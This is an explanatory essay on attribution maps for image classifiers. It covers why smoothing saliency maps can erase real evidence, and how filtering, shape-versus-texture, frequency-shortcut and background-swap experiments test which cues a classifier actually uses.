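# High-frequency and background cues in image classifiers, and the denoising of attribution maps

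## What an attribution map shows, and why cleaning one is risky

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "gull" or "aeroplane". The network learns from labelled examples, and nobody specifies which parts of a picture should count. An attribution map tries to show which parts the network used, by giving each pixel a share of the credit for the classifier's output in an image-shaped array. Auditors use such maps to catch cases like the one described in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020), in which a cancer classifier did well on its benchmark by responding to the rulers that dermatologists lay beside lesions they already suspect.

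The maps are often hard to read. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) described highlighted pixels that look randomly chosen to a human eye, and researchers have since proposed many ways of cleaning up the maps.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a gull against a blue sky, and the attribution map shows bright specks on the wing and all over the sky. The classifier may be using the sky, which is plausible because gulls appear in front of sky more often than dogs do. Or it may ignore the sky, and the specks come from the way the map was made. Removing the specks from the sky improves the map if the classifier ignores the sky, but if it uses the sky, removing them hides the evidence.

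Here, the foreground is the pixels of the labelled object, and the background is all the other pixels. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) divides images the same way. Evidence is image content that changes the model's score for the class when that content alone is changed, whether or not a person finds it meaningful. Noise is attribution that corresponds to no evidence. A map that looks speckled is grainy, but determining whether it is also noisy requires testing the classifier.

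### Scores and gradients

For each class the network computes one number, the score or logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. A function called softmax turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

With only two classes, a gull logit of 5 and an aeroplane logit of 2 give "gull" a probability of about 95 percent.

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the image. Raise the brightness of one pixel by a tiny amount, leave everything else alone, and divide the change in the score by the change in brightness: that is the pixel's slope. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, yields all the slopes in a single backward pass. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew these slopes as a picture, and they justified it by starting from a classifier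 that merely adds up weighted pixels, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$. There the size of a pixel's weight plainly measures its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image $I_0$ it behaves approximately like one, with weights

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The gradient map is a picture of $w$.

A gradient map describes the classifier only close to the given image. Suppose the gull score climbs as the beak gets sharper and then levels off. In a photograph with a very sharp beak, the score has already levelled off, so the beak's slope is near zero, although painting the beak out would lower the score a lot. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this flattening, called saturation, among the known weaknesses of gradient maps. A dark area in the map therefore doesn't prove that the classifier ignores that part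 of the image.

The map also depends on which score the slopes are taken from. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that the slopes of the softmax probability can produce a very different map. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) explain that adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. In the two-class example, suppose we add ten times the brightness of one sky pixel to both logits. The gull stays at 95 percent and no photograph changes its label, but the slope of the gull logit at that pixel grows by 10. This doesn't prove that ordinary training produces such networks, but it does mean that a speck in the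 sky can mark something that raises every class's logit equally and has no effect on which class is chosen. For tests that delete pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the logit alone.

### From slopes to a picture

Slopes can be positive or negative, each colour pixel has three of them, and a few are far larger than the rest. Drawing a map requires deciding how to handle each of these properties, and authors make different choices.

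Most attribution maps show the absolute value of each pixel's slope. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They offered a plausible reason, which is that the slopes for a dark ball on a bright background have the opposite sign from those for a bright ball on a dark background, even though both images show a ball. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, where the stroke is always white.

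The slopes for the three colour channels must then be combined into one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude of the three. *Pic2Spec* (2026), whose model predicts a cell's Raman spectrum (a chemical fingerprint) from a microscope image, averages the absolute slopes and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues summed the signed slopes. The choice affects how bright a pixel looks on the map, and whether it appears at all. A pixel with slopes of +3 in red, −3 in green and 0 in blue gets a value of 3 from the maximum, 2 from the average of absolute values before rescaling, and 0 from the signed sum.

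The last step is clipping, which caps extreme values before the map is rescaled. If one pixel has a slope of 100 and the others lie near 1, rescaling to the range 0 to 1 without a cap leaves a single white dot on black. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile, and Kim and colleagues cap colour maps at the 0.5th and 99.5th. In a map of 40,000 pixels, a cap at the 99th percentile gives the top 400 the same brightness and spreads the remaining 39,600 over the whole brightness range. This makes the map legible, but it also makes small slopes in the sky visible. Rescaling each map separately also makes a map whose slopes are all tiny look as bright as any other, so how grainy a map looks depends partly on these display choices.

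### Spatial frequency and the cut-off

Many cleaning methods blur or filter the map. Understanding them requires the idea of spatial frequency, which is how fast brightness changes across an image. *Efficient Transformations in Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) follows the usual convention of associating low frequencies with smooth regions and large changes of colour, and high frequencies with edges, texture and fine patterns.

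A row of four pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the brightnesses be 9, 3, 7, 1. The row is the sum of three simpler rows:

| Component | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (no cycles) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow wave (one cycle per row) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fast wave (two cycles per row) | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Sum | 9 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The Fourier transform finds these components, and the Fourier spectrum shows how strong each one is. In this example, the fast wave is the strongest component after the average. A photograph can be broken down the same way, except that its waves also have a direction. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) explains that each point of the photograph's spectrum stands for one frequency and that there are as many points as pixels. The transform therefore loses no information.

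A filter keeps the components on one side of a cut-off frequency and drops the rest. With the cut-off between one and two cycles per row, a low-pass filter keeps the components below it and returns 6, 6, 4, 4, a bright half and a darker half. A high-pass filter keeps the components above it and returns 3, −3, 3, −3.

When the row is part of an attribution map, the result depends on whether we take absolute values before or after filtering. This low-pass filter reduces the signed slopes 3, −3, 3, −3 to zero. If we take absolute values first, the row becomes 3, 3, 3, 3, which the filter leaves unchanged because it is constant.

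*Efficient Transformations* describes removing high frequencies as a common way to reduce noise while keeping the essential low-frequency content. This is often reasonable for a photograph with sensor noise, but it assumes that the fine detail is noise. If the row 9, 3, 7, 1 crosses a barred feather, the fine detail is the bars, and the filter removes them.

### Two classifiers with the same map

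The risk in cleaning a map is easiest to see with two invented classifiers that read only this row of four pixels.

The striped classifier is a weighted sum with weights 11, −9, 11, −9, so its gradient map is those same four numbers for every image. Its score for the row 9, 3, 7, 1 is 140. Low-passing the row to 6, 6, 4, 4 removes the alternation between neighbours and lowers the score to 20, so the alternation accounts for 120 of the original 140.

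The rippled classifier sums the four brightnesses, each with weight 1, and adds a ripple to each one. The ripple changes a pixel's contribution by at most 0.01, but it oscillates so fast that its slope ranges from −10 to +10. If the ripple is rising most steeply at the brightnesses of pixels 1 and 3 and falling most steeply at those of pixels 2 and 4, the gradient map is again 11, −9, 11, −9. The score is 20 for the original row and within 0.04 of 20 for the low-passed row.

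Cleaning both maps with the low-pass filter turns each into 1, 1, 1, 1. This is right for the rippled classifier, since each pixel does count about equally and the grain was noise. For the striped classifier it is badly wrong, because the filter has removed almost everything that classifier responds to. The original maps contained identical numbers, so inspecting them could not distinguish the two classifiers, but changing the picture and measuring the score did.

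In a real network, one map may well contain both kinds of grain. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that one cannot know beforehand whether the grain reflects how a network classifies or has a more superficial cause. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still called it uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the learned model or comes from the attribution method, though it smoothed its maps.

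### What the model uses, what is informative, what a person would look at

The specks in the sky are confusing partly because people mix up three questions: whether the classifier uses the sky, whether the sky is informative about the label, and whether a person naming the bird would look there. Any combination of answers is possible.

Use without information sounds impossible, but it is common. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, explain it with what statisticians call a suppressor: an input that says nothing about the label by itself but helps the model subtract a disturbance from another input. Suppose the sky pixel records only how bright the day is, and gulls turn up equally often on bright and dull days. Suppose also that a bright sky makes the camera render the bird darker, so that

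wing pixel = gull signal − sky brightness.

The best classifier adds the two pixels, which cancels the brightness. Its gradient map gives the sky and wing pixels equal weight. The sky pixel does affect the score, since editing it alone would change the result, but it can't be used by itself to tell whether there is a gull.

A suppressor can be the brightest thing in the map. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, correlated disturbances affect an informative input and a suppressor. If the correlation is 0.8 and the disturbance is five times as large in the informative input, their formula for the best linear classifier gives the suppressor four times the informative input's weight. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023; XAI means explainable AI) adds that keeping only the top-ranked inputs generally does not fix this, and that people who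 hear that an input is "important" tend to assume it has a statistical link with the label. For images, Haufe and colleagues name lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target as possible suppressors.

Classifiers can also rely on pixels that a person would not look at. Carter and colleagues masked 95 percent of the pixels in the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, keeping the 5 percent chosen to preserve the classifier's confidence. Classifiers of the time still labeled the images with high confidence, although people could make out nothing meaningful in what was left. New classifiers trained only on these scattered pixels lost little accuracy on unseen test images, so the pixels were informative, at least within that benchmark. An analyst who cleans a map until it looks sensible would delete this kind of evidence.

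Here, faithfulness means how well a map matches what the model uses. A map that covers only the gull will please a viewer but may not be faithful.

### The order of work

Since we can't tell from an attribution map alone whether its grain is noise, the analyst should test the classifier first. The analyst changes the sky, or filters out the fine texture, and measures the classifier's reliance on that cue by the loss in score or accuracy. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammogram classifiers, fills in a lesion from the surrounding tissue, measures the drop in the score, and subtracts the average drop for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The same test would work for a patch of sky. The subtraction is needed because any edit might lower the score, even if the classifier doesn't use the region that was edited.

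The analyst computes the map only after that, keeping the raw signed slopes and recording which score, channel rule and caps were used. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, so a map without such a record is hard to interpret.

The next step is to find the source of the grain. The mammography audit has two useful controls for this: a map of conspicuous spots computed from the image without a classifier, and maps from networks whose learned weights were replaced with random ones. Specks that remain with random weights depend little on what the classifier learned.

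The cleaning method should depend on the diagnosis. The low-pass filter flattened the maps of both the rippled and the striped classifier. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly perturbed copies of the image, would flatten only the rippled classifier's map.

After cleaning the map, the analyst alters the parts of the photograph that are now dark in the map. If this lowers the classifier's probability for "gull" more than comparable edits elsewhere do, the cleaning removed evidence the classifier was using.

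## Testing which textures and spatial frequencies a classifier uses

Before computing an attribution map of the gull photograph, the analyst wants to know whether the classifier needs the fine bars on the feathers, the outline of the bird, or the arrangement of beak, eye and wing. Researchers have tested for such cues by filtering the images, making two cues conflict, suppressing one cue at a time, and searching for a few frequencies that are enough to identify a class. The results often seem to contradict one another, largely because the experiments remove different things but researchers describe those things with the same words.

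### Texture, high frequency and local shape

Texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, like feather bars or wire mesh. Local shape is the arrangement of edges in a small part of the object, like the hook of a beak. Both can produce high frequencies. The terms overlap so much that Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, count high-frequency variation as part of texture. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small filters at every position in the image.)

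A sharp edge contains high frequencies even where there is no texture. For example, a row of four pixels that crosses from dark rock to a white wing, with brightnesses 1, 9, 9, 9, contains the fast wave −2, 2, −2, 2. A low-pass filter that removes this wave returns 3, 7, 11, 7. This makes the edge more gradual, but it also adds a ripple that leaves one pixel brighter than any in the original. So when a classifier does worse on low-passed pictures, the cause may be the lost texture, the blurred outlines or the added ripples.

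Texture can also be coarse. In a close-up of a zebra, the stripes change slowly from pixel to pixel, so a mild low-pass filter leaves them intact. Local shape can vanish while texture and high frequencies remain. When Burgert and colleagues cut images into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, their measures of texture did not fall, but their measure of edge structure dropped to 0.18 on a scale where the original image scores 1.

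The strength of each frequency doesn't show where the crests of each wave fall, which is called phase. In the earlier row 9, 3, 7, 1, moving the fast wave along by one pixel gives 3, 9, 1, 7, which changes the picture but not the strength of any component. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a network on noise that matched simulated fog in its typical strength at each frequency, but accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, tested over 150 models on photographs whose phases had been swapped. The more accurate models followed the phase more closely, as people do, but even the best reached only about half of human performance.

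### Filtering the images

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, made copies of a dataset in which people could still recognise the objects but the frequencies differed. One copy of CIFAR-10, whose photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels, kept only the frequencies within 11 steps of the centre of the spectrum, about 37 percent of them. Another copy lacked a random tenth of all frequencies, the same ones in every image. They trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on every version. The errors, in percent, were:

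| Training images | Original test images | Low-passed test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Low-passed | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three together | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The network trained on original images had an error rate 18 points higher when the fine detail was removed. Much of that increase may have come from the images being unfamiliar, rather than from heavy reliance on fine detail. The task hardly requires fine detail, since a network trained without it had an error rate of only 6.4 percent on the originals. The random filter gives a rough idea of the effect of unfamiliarity, because it targets no particular scale and still doubled the error. Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn surface statistics instead of abstract concepts, but their results support the narrower claim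 that a network becomes tuned to the frequencies of its training images.

The size of the effect also depends on the dataset. The error on photographs of house numbers rose from 1.9 to 8.3 percent with a much harsher filter that kept only frequencies within 4.25 steps of the centre. Depth made little difference, as a 92-layer network misclassified 25.8 percent of the low-passed CIFAR-10 images.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They printed eight test images that a network labelled correctly from the high-frequency part alone but wrongly from the low-frequency part. People can barely make out the high-frequency parts, while the low-frequency parts look almost like the originals. Because they picked these eight, the examples show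 that this can happen but not how often.

They also trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies and tested them on ordinary images. With the cut-off at radius 4, training on low frequencies gave 61.7 percent accuracy and training on high frequencies gave 20.0 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With higher cut-offs, the networks trained on high frequencies stayed within three percentage points of guessing. These networks had not been trained on the strong low frequencies that ordinary images contain, which may have completely disrupted their predictions. Their low accuracy therefore doesn't show that high frequencies carry little information about the label.

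Yin and colleagues avoided that mismatch by filtering both the training and the test images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, their networks reached about 50 percent accuracy on high-passed images whose content is nearly invisible to people, and over 30 percent on images so heavily low-passed that they looked like globs of colour. High and low frequencies therefore both carry a lot of information about the label.

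These training experiments measure the information in the images, since a network that receives only one band has to use it. They don't show which band a trained gull classifier uses. To test that, an analyst can keep the network fixed and add noise to the images at chosen frequencies. Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time, always of the same overall strength, and recorded the errors. Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on images with random pixel noise were much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. The same was true of a CIFAR-10 network after adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes.

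*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) compares networks with people using a noise-based procedure called critical band masking. The study found that people recognise objects through a channel one octave wide, so its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The networks' channels were two to four times as wide, so high- and low-frequency noise that did not affect people impaired the networks. Adversarial training made networks more robust but widened their channels further.

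In a noise test, sensitivity to an added frequency does not show that a classifier relies on that frequency in the original photograph. Adding a high-frequency wave to a smooth wing creates new edges, and the classifier may respond to those edges even if it does not use the fine detail already in the photograph.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to vary with the dataset, training method and architecture, so an analyst cannot rely on results from a similar model. However, the paper measured sensitivity from gradients, which are themselves noisy.

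### Blur as a test and as a cue

Blurring is the simplest low-pass test. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which weakens high frequencies gradually and so avoids the ripples that a sharp cut-off produces. Yin and colleagues found that defocus blur, which imitates an out-of-focus lens, lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 (a 50-layer CNN) on ImageNet from 76 to 50 percent, and that of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 96 to 85 percent.

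Defocus blur apparently leaves enough information to identify the class, even though the CIFAR-10 network lost those 11 points. When Yin and colleagues trained networks on other kinds of damage, including other blurs but never defocus, accuracy under defocus blur was 95 percent. The ordinary network fails to use the information that survives. A drop under blur therefore shows that the classifier's output depends on something that blur changes, but not that the label can't be found without the fine detail.

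Blur can also be a cue. Wildlife photographers often use long lenses that blur the background, while a picture of an aeroplane at its gate is usually sharp throughout. If that difference holds across a training set, a blurred background predicts "gull", and a classifier can learn to treat the absence of fine detail as evidence for that class.

Low-pass filtering whole images can't show whether a classifier uses defocus as a cue, because it blurs every background. Filtering the aeroplane picture this way might even raise its gull score. Jo and Bengio, Yin et al. and Burgert et al. all altered whole images, so their results don't show how often classifiers use this cue.

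A direct test would blur only the background of photographs that are sharp throughout and check whether the probability of "gull" rises. Blurring an equally large part of the foreground serves as a control. The reverse test needs two shots of the same scene at different focus settings, because replacing the background changes its content as well as its sharpness. If the probability responds to focus, specks that an attribution map shows in a blurred background may mark evidence the classifier uses, even though a viewer sees nothing there.

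### Setting shape against texture

Robert Geirhos and colleagues published the best-known test in 2019. They used neural style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface look of another, to make hybrids such as the shape of an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Whether a classifier labels this hybrid "aeroplane" or "clock" shows whether it used the shape or the texture. CNNs trained on ImageNet relied more on texture, while people relied more on shape, and this became the standard account of how CNNs and people differ.

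The usual summary measure is the shape bias, which is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either the shape or the texture class. It ignores all other answers. Suppose a classifier answers "aeroplane" (the shape) for 20 hybrids, "clock" (the texture) for 30, and something else for 50. Its shape bias is 40 percent, calculated from only half of its answers.

Burgert and colleagues make three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues ran the test:

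- The texture cue isn't pure. Style transfer also copies colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may come from a fragment of a clock face.
- Style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object. CNNs pool local evidence from all over the image, so the texture class gets a much larger area to work with.
- The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes. This may have nudged them towards shape, especially when they were unsure.

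The third objection concerns only the human results. The other two concern the networks, but I don't think they overturn the observation that networks followed the texture image more often than people did. They make it unclear whether the cause was the repeating pattern, the colour, the bits of outline or the sheer area.

They also object to asking which cue a classifier prefers when cues conflict. A classifier that prefers texture when texture fills the picture may still lose little accuracy when the texture is removed from an ordinary photograph. An analyst explaining a decision about an ordinary photograph needs to know the size of that loss. Preference under conflict could still matter for a classifier that will meet odd combinations, such as a gull in an oil slick.

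Shape bias seems to reflect a stable property of a network, though that property may need a different name. Subramanian and colleagues found that properties of a network's frequency channel explain 51 percent of the variation in shape bias between networks. Garity and colleagues found that models with a stronger shape bias also did better in their phase-swapping test.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

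Burgert and colleagues removed cues from images instead of putting cues in conflict. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories and made four altered versions of each photograph. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid of pieces disrupts global shape, and shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts local shape. Converting to greyscale removes colour. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours that are both close by and similar in colour. This smooths gentle surface variation but mostly preserves strong edges.

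Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of 16 words, which avoids the silhouette problem. Twelve networks classified the same pictures. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each kept:

| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80 | 83 | 28 | 92 |
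| ResNet-50, newer training | 87 | 94 | 62 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 93 | 95 | 65 | 97 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 89 | 87 | 24 | 99 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 92 | 93 | 64 | 98 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 95 | 96 | 76 | 98 |

On these figures, the standard ResNet-50 depends far more on local shape than on texture. The same architecture went from 28 to 62 percent with a newer training recipe, so the weakness isn't built into CNNs. But EfficientNet also had a modern recipe and kept only 24 percent, so a modern recipe doesn't guarantee a high score.

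CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, came closest to people on texture and on both kinds of shape, while EfficientNet was marginally closer on colour. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions lead a network to rely more on meaning and less on surface detail. That is plausible, but CLIP also differs from the other models in the number and variety of its training images. All twelve architectures predate 2025, and CLIP only matches images to captions, so these results may not apply to current systems that write answers about images.

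Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter leaves 49 percent of the high-frequency energy and 55 percent of the local variation in brightness. Some of the remaining energy belongs to edges, which the filter is supposed to keep, but images described as "without texture" still have roughly half their texture. The 6 by 6 shuffle is a stronger treatment, leaving less than a fifth of the edge structure. We therefore can't tell which cue matters more by comparing the drop to 80 percent after the filter with the drop to 28 percent after the shuffle. Gaussian blur would remove more of the high-frequency energy, leaving 31 percent, but it also damages shape more.

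Shuffling also creates seams where the pieces meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only the seams onto intact images. With an 8 by 8 grid, the seams alone brought the standard ResNet-50 down to 54 percent, and full shuffling brought it down to 7. They conclude that seams can't explain the whole effect, which is right, but the seams explain a good deal of it. For the ResNet-50 with newer training, a 4 by 4 grid of seams gave 87 percent and actual shuffling gave 84. Most of that loss came from the lines. (The lines also interrupt some real edges, so even this control is not clean.)

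The newer recipe may have an unfair advantage here as well. It includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, so the network has already been trained on images with seams. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between training techniques and test alterations may affect their results. Some of the rise from 28 to 62 percent may therefore reflect tolerance of pasted rectangles rather than a broader use of evidence.

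These results also depend on the choice of pictures and the scoring. The pictures were mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and the scoring did not penalize confusions within a category, such as one dog breed for another. On the whole of ImageNet, with all 1,000 classes scored separately, an average of 62 percent of accuracy remained without texture and 24 percent without local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88 percent of classes, but removing texture caused nearly twice as large a loss as in the easier test. I suspect this is because the full set requires finer distinctions, and coat and plumage often separate one breed or species from another.

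The paper's title overstates the experimental results. They are good evidence that texture isn't the main cue for most ImageNet classes, but not that texture is unimportant. It could be decisive for a gull classifier that must tell several species apart.

Other kinds of image gave different results. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that chance is 0 and the original accuracy is 1:

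$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

ResNet-50s were trained from scratch on five medical datasets and five sets of aerial or satellite images. Most of the medical models performed much worse without colour, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin. Removing texture moderately reduced performance on tissue and blood-cell images and barely affected it on retinas and skin. The retina and skin models were already weak, at 44 and 54 percent average accuracy per class, so I would put less weight on their results. The aerial models depended most on texture, as expected with classes such as farmland and housing. Pretraining on ImageNet made the aerial models less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour, by up to 20 percent.

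### Searching for frequencies that are enough

Filters cut the spectrum into low and high, but a class might depend on a scattered set of frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for such sets, which they call frequency shortcuts. The number of possible sets is far too large to try them all, so they narrowed it down in rounds. For ImageNet the search goes like this:

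1. Divide the spectrum of a 224 by 224 image into blocks of 56 by 56 frequencies.
2. Draw 500 random masks that each keep 60 percent of the blocks. For each mask, filter a sample of training images so that only those frequencies remain. Record the network's loss for each class separately (the loss is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability).
3. For each class, keep the masks with the lowest loss.
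4. Repeat inside the surviving masks with smaller blocks, whose sides are 28, 14, 8, 4 and finally 2 frequencies long. Each round again keeps 60 percent of what was left, and the later rounds draw up to 2,000 masks.

After six rounds, each class has one winning mask. It contains about 5 percent of the spectrum, because $0.6^6 \approx 0.047$, or roughly 2,300 of 50,000 frequencies. The figure of 5 percent is therefore a setting of the search and not a discovery about networks. The discovery is how many classes the network still recognises at that setting. This table counts the classes, out of 1,000, for which a network still labelled more than a given share of test images correctly:

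| | More than 10% correct | More than 50% correct | More than 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT (a transformer with convolutions) | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Weak shortcuts are therefore common and strong ones rare. Stopping after three rounds leaves 22 percent of the frequencies, and ResNet-50 then exceeds the 50 percent threshold for 782 classes. This high count is not very surprising, because the filtered images look much like the originals.

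A twentieth of the spectrum can be enough to classify an image of a repeating pattern, because such a pattern concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, set by its spacing and direction. For wire mesh, a mask that keeps those frequencies preserves the mesh and removes nearly everything else. The only class above 90 percent for ResNet-18 was "window screen".

The search tests frequencies in combination, whereas an older method removed them one at a time. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the search found strong shortcuts for six classes, and the older method found them for only two. When Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio repeated the search on CIFAR-10, different runs selected different frequencies, but these produced similar-looking stripes. It is therefore safer to describe a shortcut by the pattern it leaves in the image than by a list of frequencies.

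ResNet-18 recognised 66 percent of the original photographs of window screens and 94 percent of the filtered ones. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio take this as a sign that the network depends mainly on the frequencies the filter keeps and has learned little else about the class. But the filter itself may put a mesh-like pattern on any image. Their score can't rule this out because it counts only images that really belong to the class. Testing it would require applying the same filter to images of other classes, such as gulls and teapots, and counting how many the network labels as window screens.

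Like the 5 percent of pixels that Carter and colleagues kept, a winning mask shows that a small part of the image can be sufficient for classification. It doesn't show how much the network relies on that part, since the network may have plenty of other evidence for the same class. To measure reliance, the analyst would delete the winning frequencies, keep the other 95 percent, and see how far the accuracy falls.

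Whether a shortcut does harm depends on whether new images still contain the pattern. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio compared classes with and without shortcuts on several test sets. The shortcut classes did better on newly collected photographs, on images with simulated damage such as noise or fog, and under a simple adversarial attack, all of which mostly preserve texture. On black-and-white sketches, the two groups did about equally well. The shortcut classes did worse on cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions.

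I find the results on renditions the most convincing part of this comparison. The networks already recognised shortcut classes better than other classes on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so their higher accuracy on shortcut classes in similar photographs may only mean that those classes are easy. On renditions, they recognised shortcut classes less well than the others, even though those classes had been easier on ordinary photographs. CCT also shows that a network with many shortcuts needn't be fragile. It had by far the most shortcuts, yet it scored 58 percent on damaged images, while ResNet-50, which was almost equally accurate on clean images, scored 49 percent.

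Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio regard frequency shortcuts as a cause of texture bias, while Burgert and colleagues deny that classifiers have an inherent texture bias. Their results differ less than these positions suggest. At the 50 percent mark, the search found shortcuts in 2 to 14 percent of ImageNet classes, and in the suppression test 12 percent of classes did not depend more on local shape than on texture. Zebras had a strong shortcut in the ten-class search, and in the other study they were still recognized unusually well after shuffling. Neither percentage shows which cues a classifier uses for the gull, so the analyst has to run the tests on that class.

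## Testing whether a classifier uses the background

The tests for texture and spatial frequency altered the whole picture, so they can't show whether the classifier uses the gull or the sky behind it. To test this, the analyst has to change either the object or the background and keep the other the same. Researchers have pasted objects onto new backgrounds, hidden the objects, added random noise to one region at a time, and searched for the few pixels that keep a classifier confident. As with filtering, accuracy may fall partly because the edited pictures are unfamiliar to the classifier.

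### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a set of test images called ImageNet-9. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) with 450 test images each. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its surroundings, and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. Each picture then exists in eight versions:

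| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | kept | kept |
| Mixed-Same | kept | from another picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | kept | from a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | kept | from a picture of the next class on the list |
| Only-FG | kept | black |
| No-FG | black silhouette | kept |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | kept |
| Only-BG-T | covered with copies of a background strip | kept |

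The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. For a ResNet-50 trained on the whole of ImageNet, it is

$$82.3 - 76.3 = 6.0 \text{ points.}$$

The next table gives the same calculation for ResNet-50s trained on different images. IN-9L contains all the ImageNet pictures of the nine classes, about four times as many as ImageNet-9.

| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
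|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| IN-9L | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| ImageNet-9, Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 20.2 |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | −0.2 |

The gap was 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for five trained on IN-9L. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Splitting the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding training images hardly changed it.

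Mixed-Same controls for the damage from cutting and pasting. A pasted object has rough edges and often carries a sliver of its old background, and these defects may lower a network's accuracy even if it ignores backgrounds. Both mixed versions have the same defects, so subtracting one accuracy from the other removes most of their effect. The control matters for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which lost 13.9 points between Original and Mixed-Same, more than twice its background gap. Comparing Original directly with Mixed-Rand would have given a "background effect" of 19.9 points.

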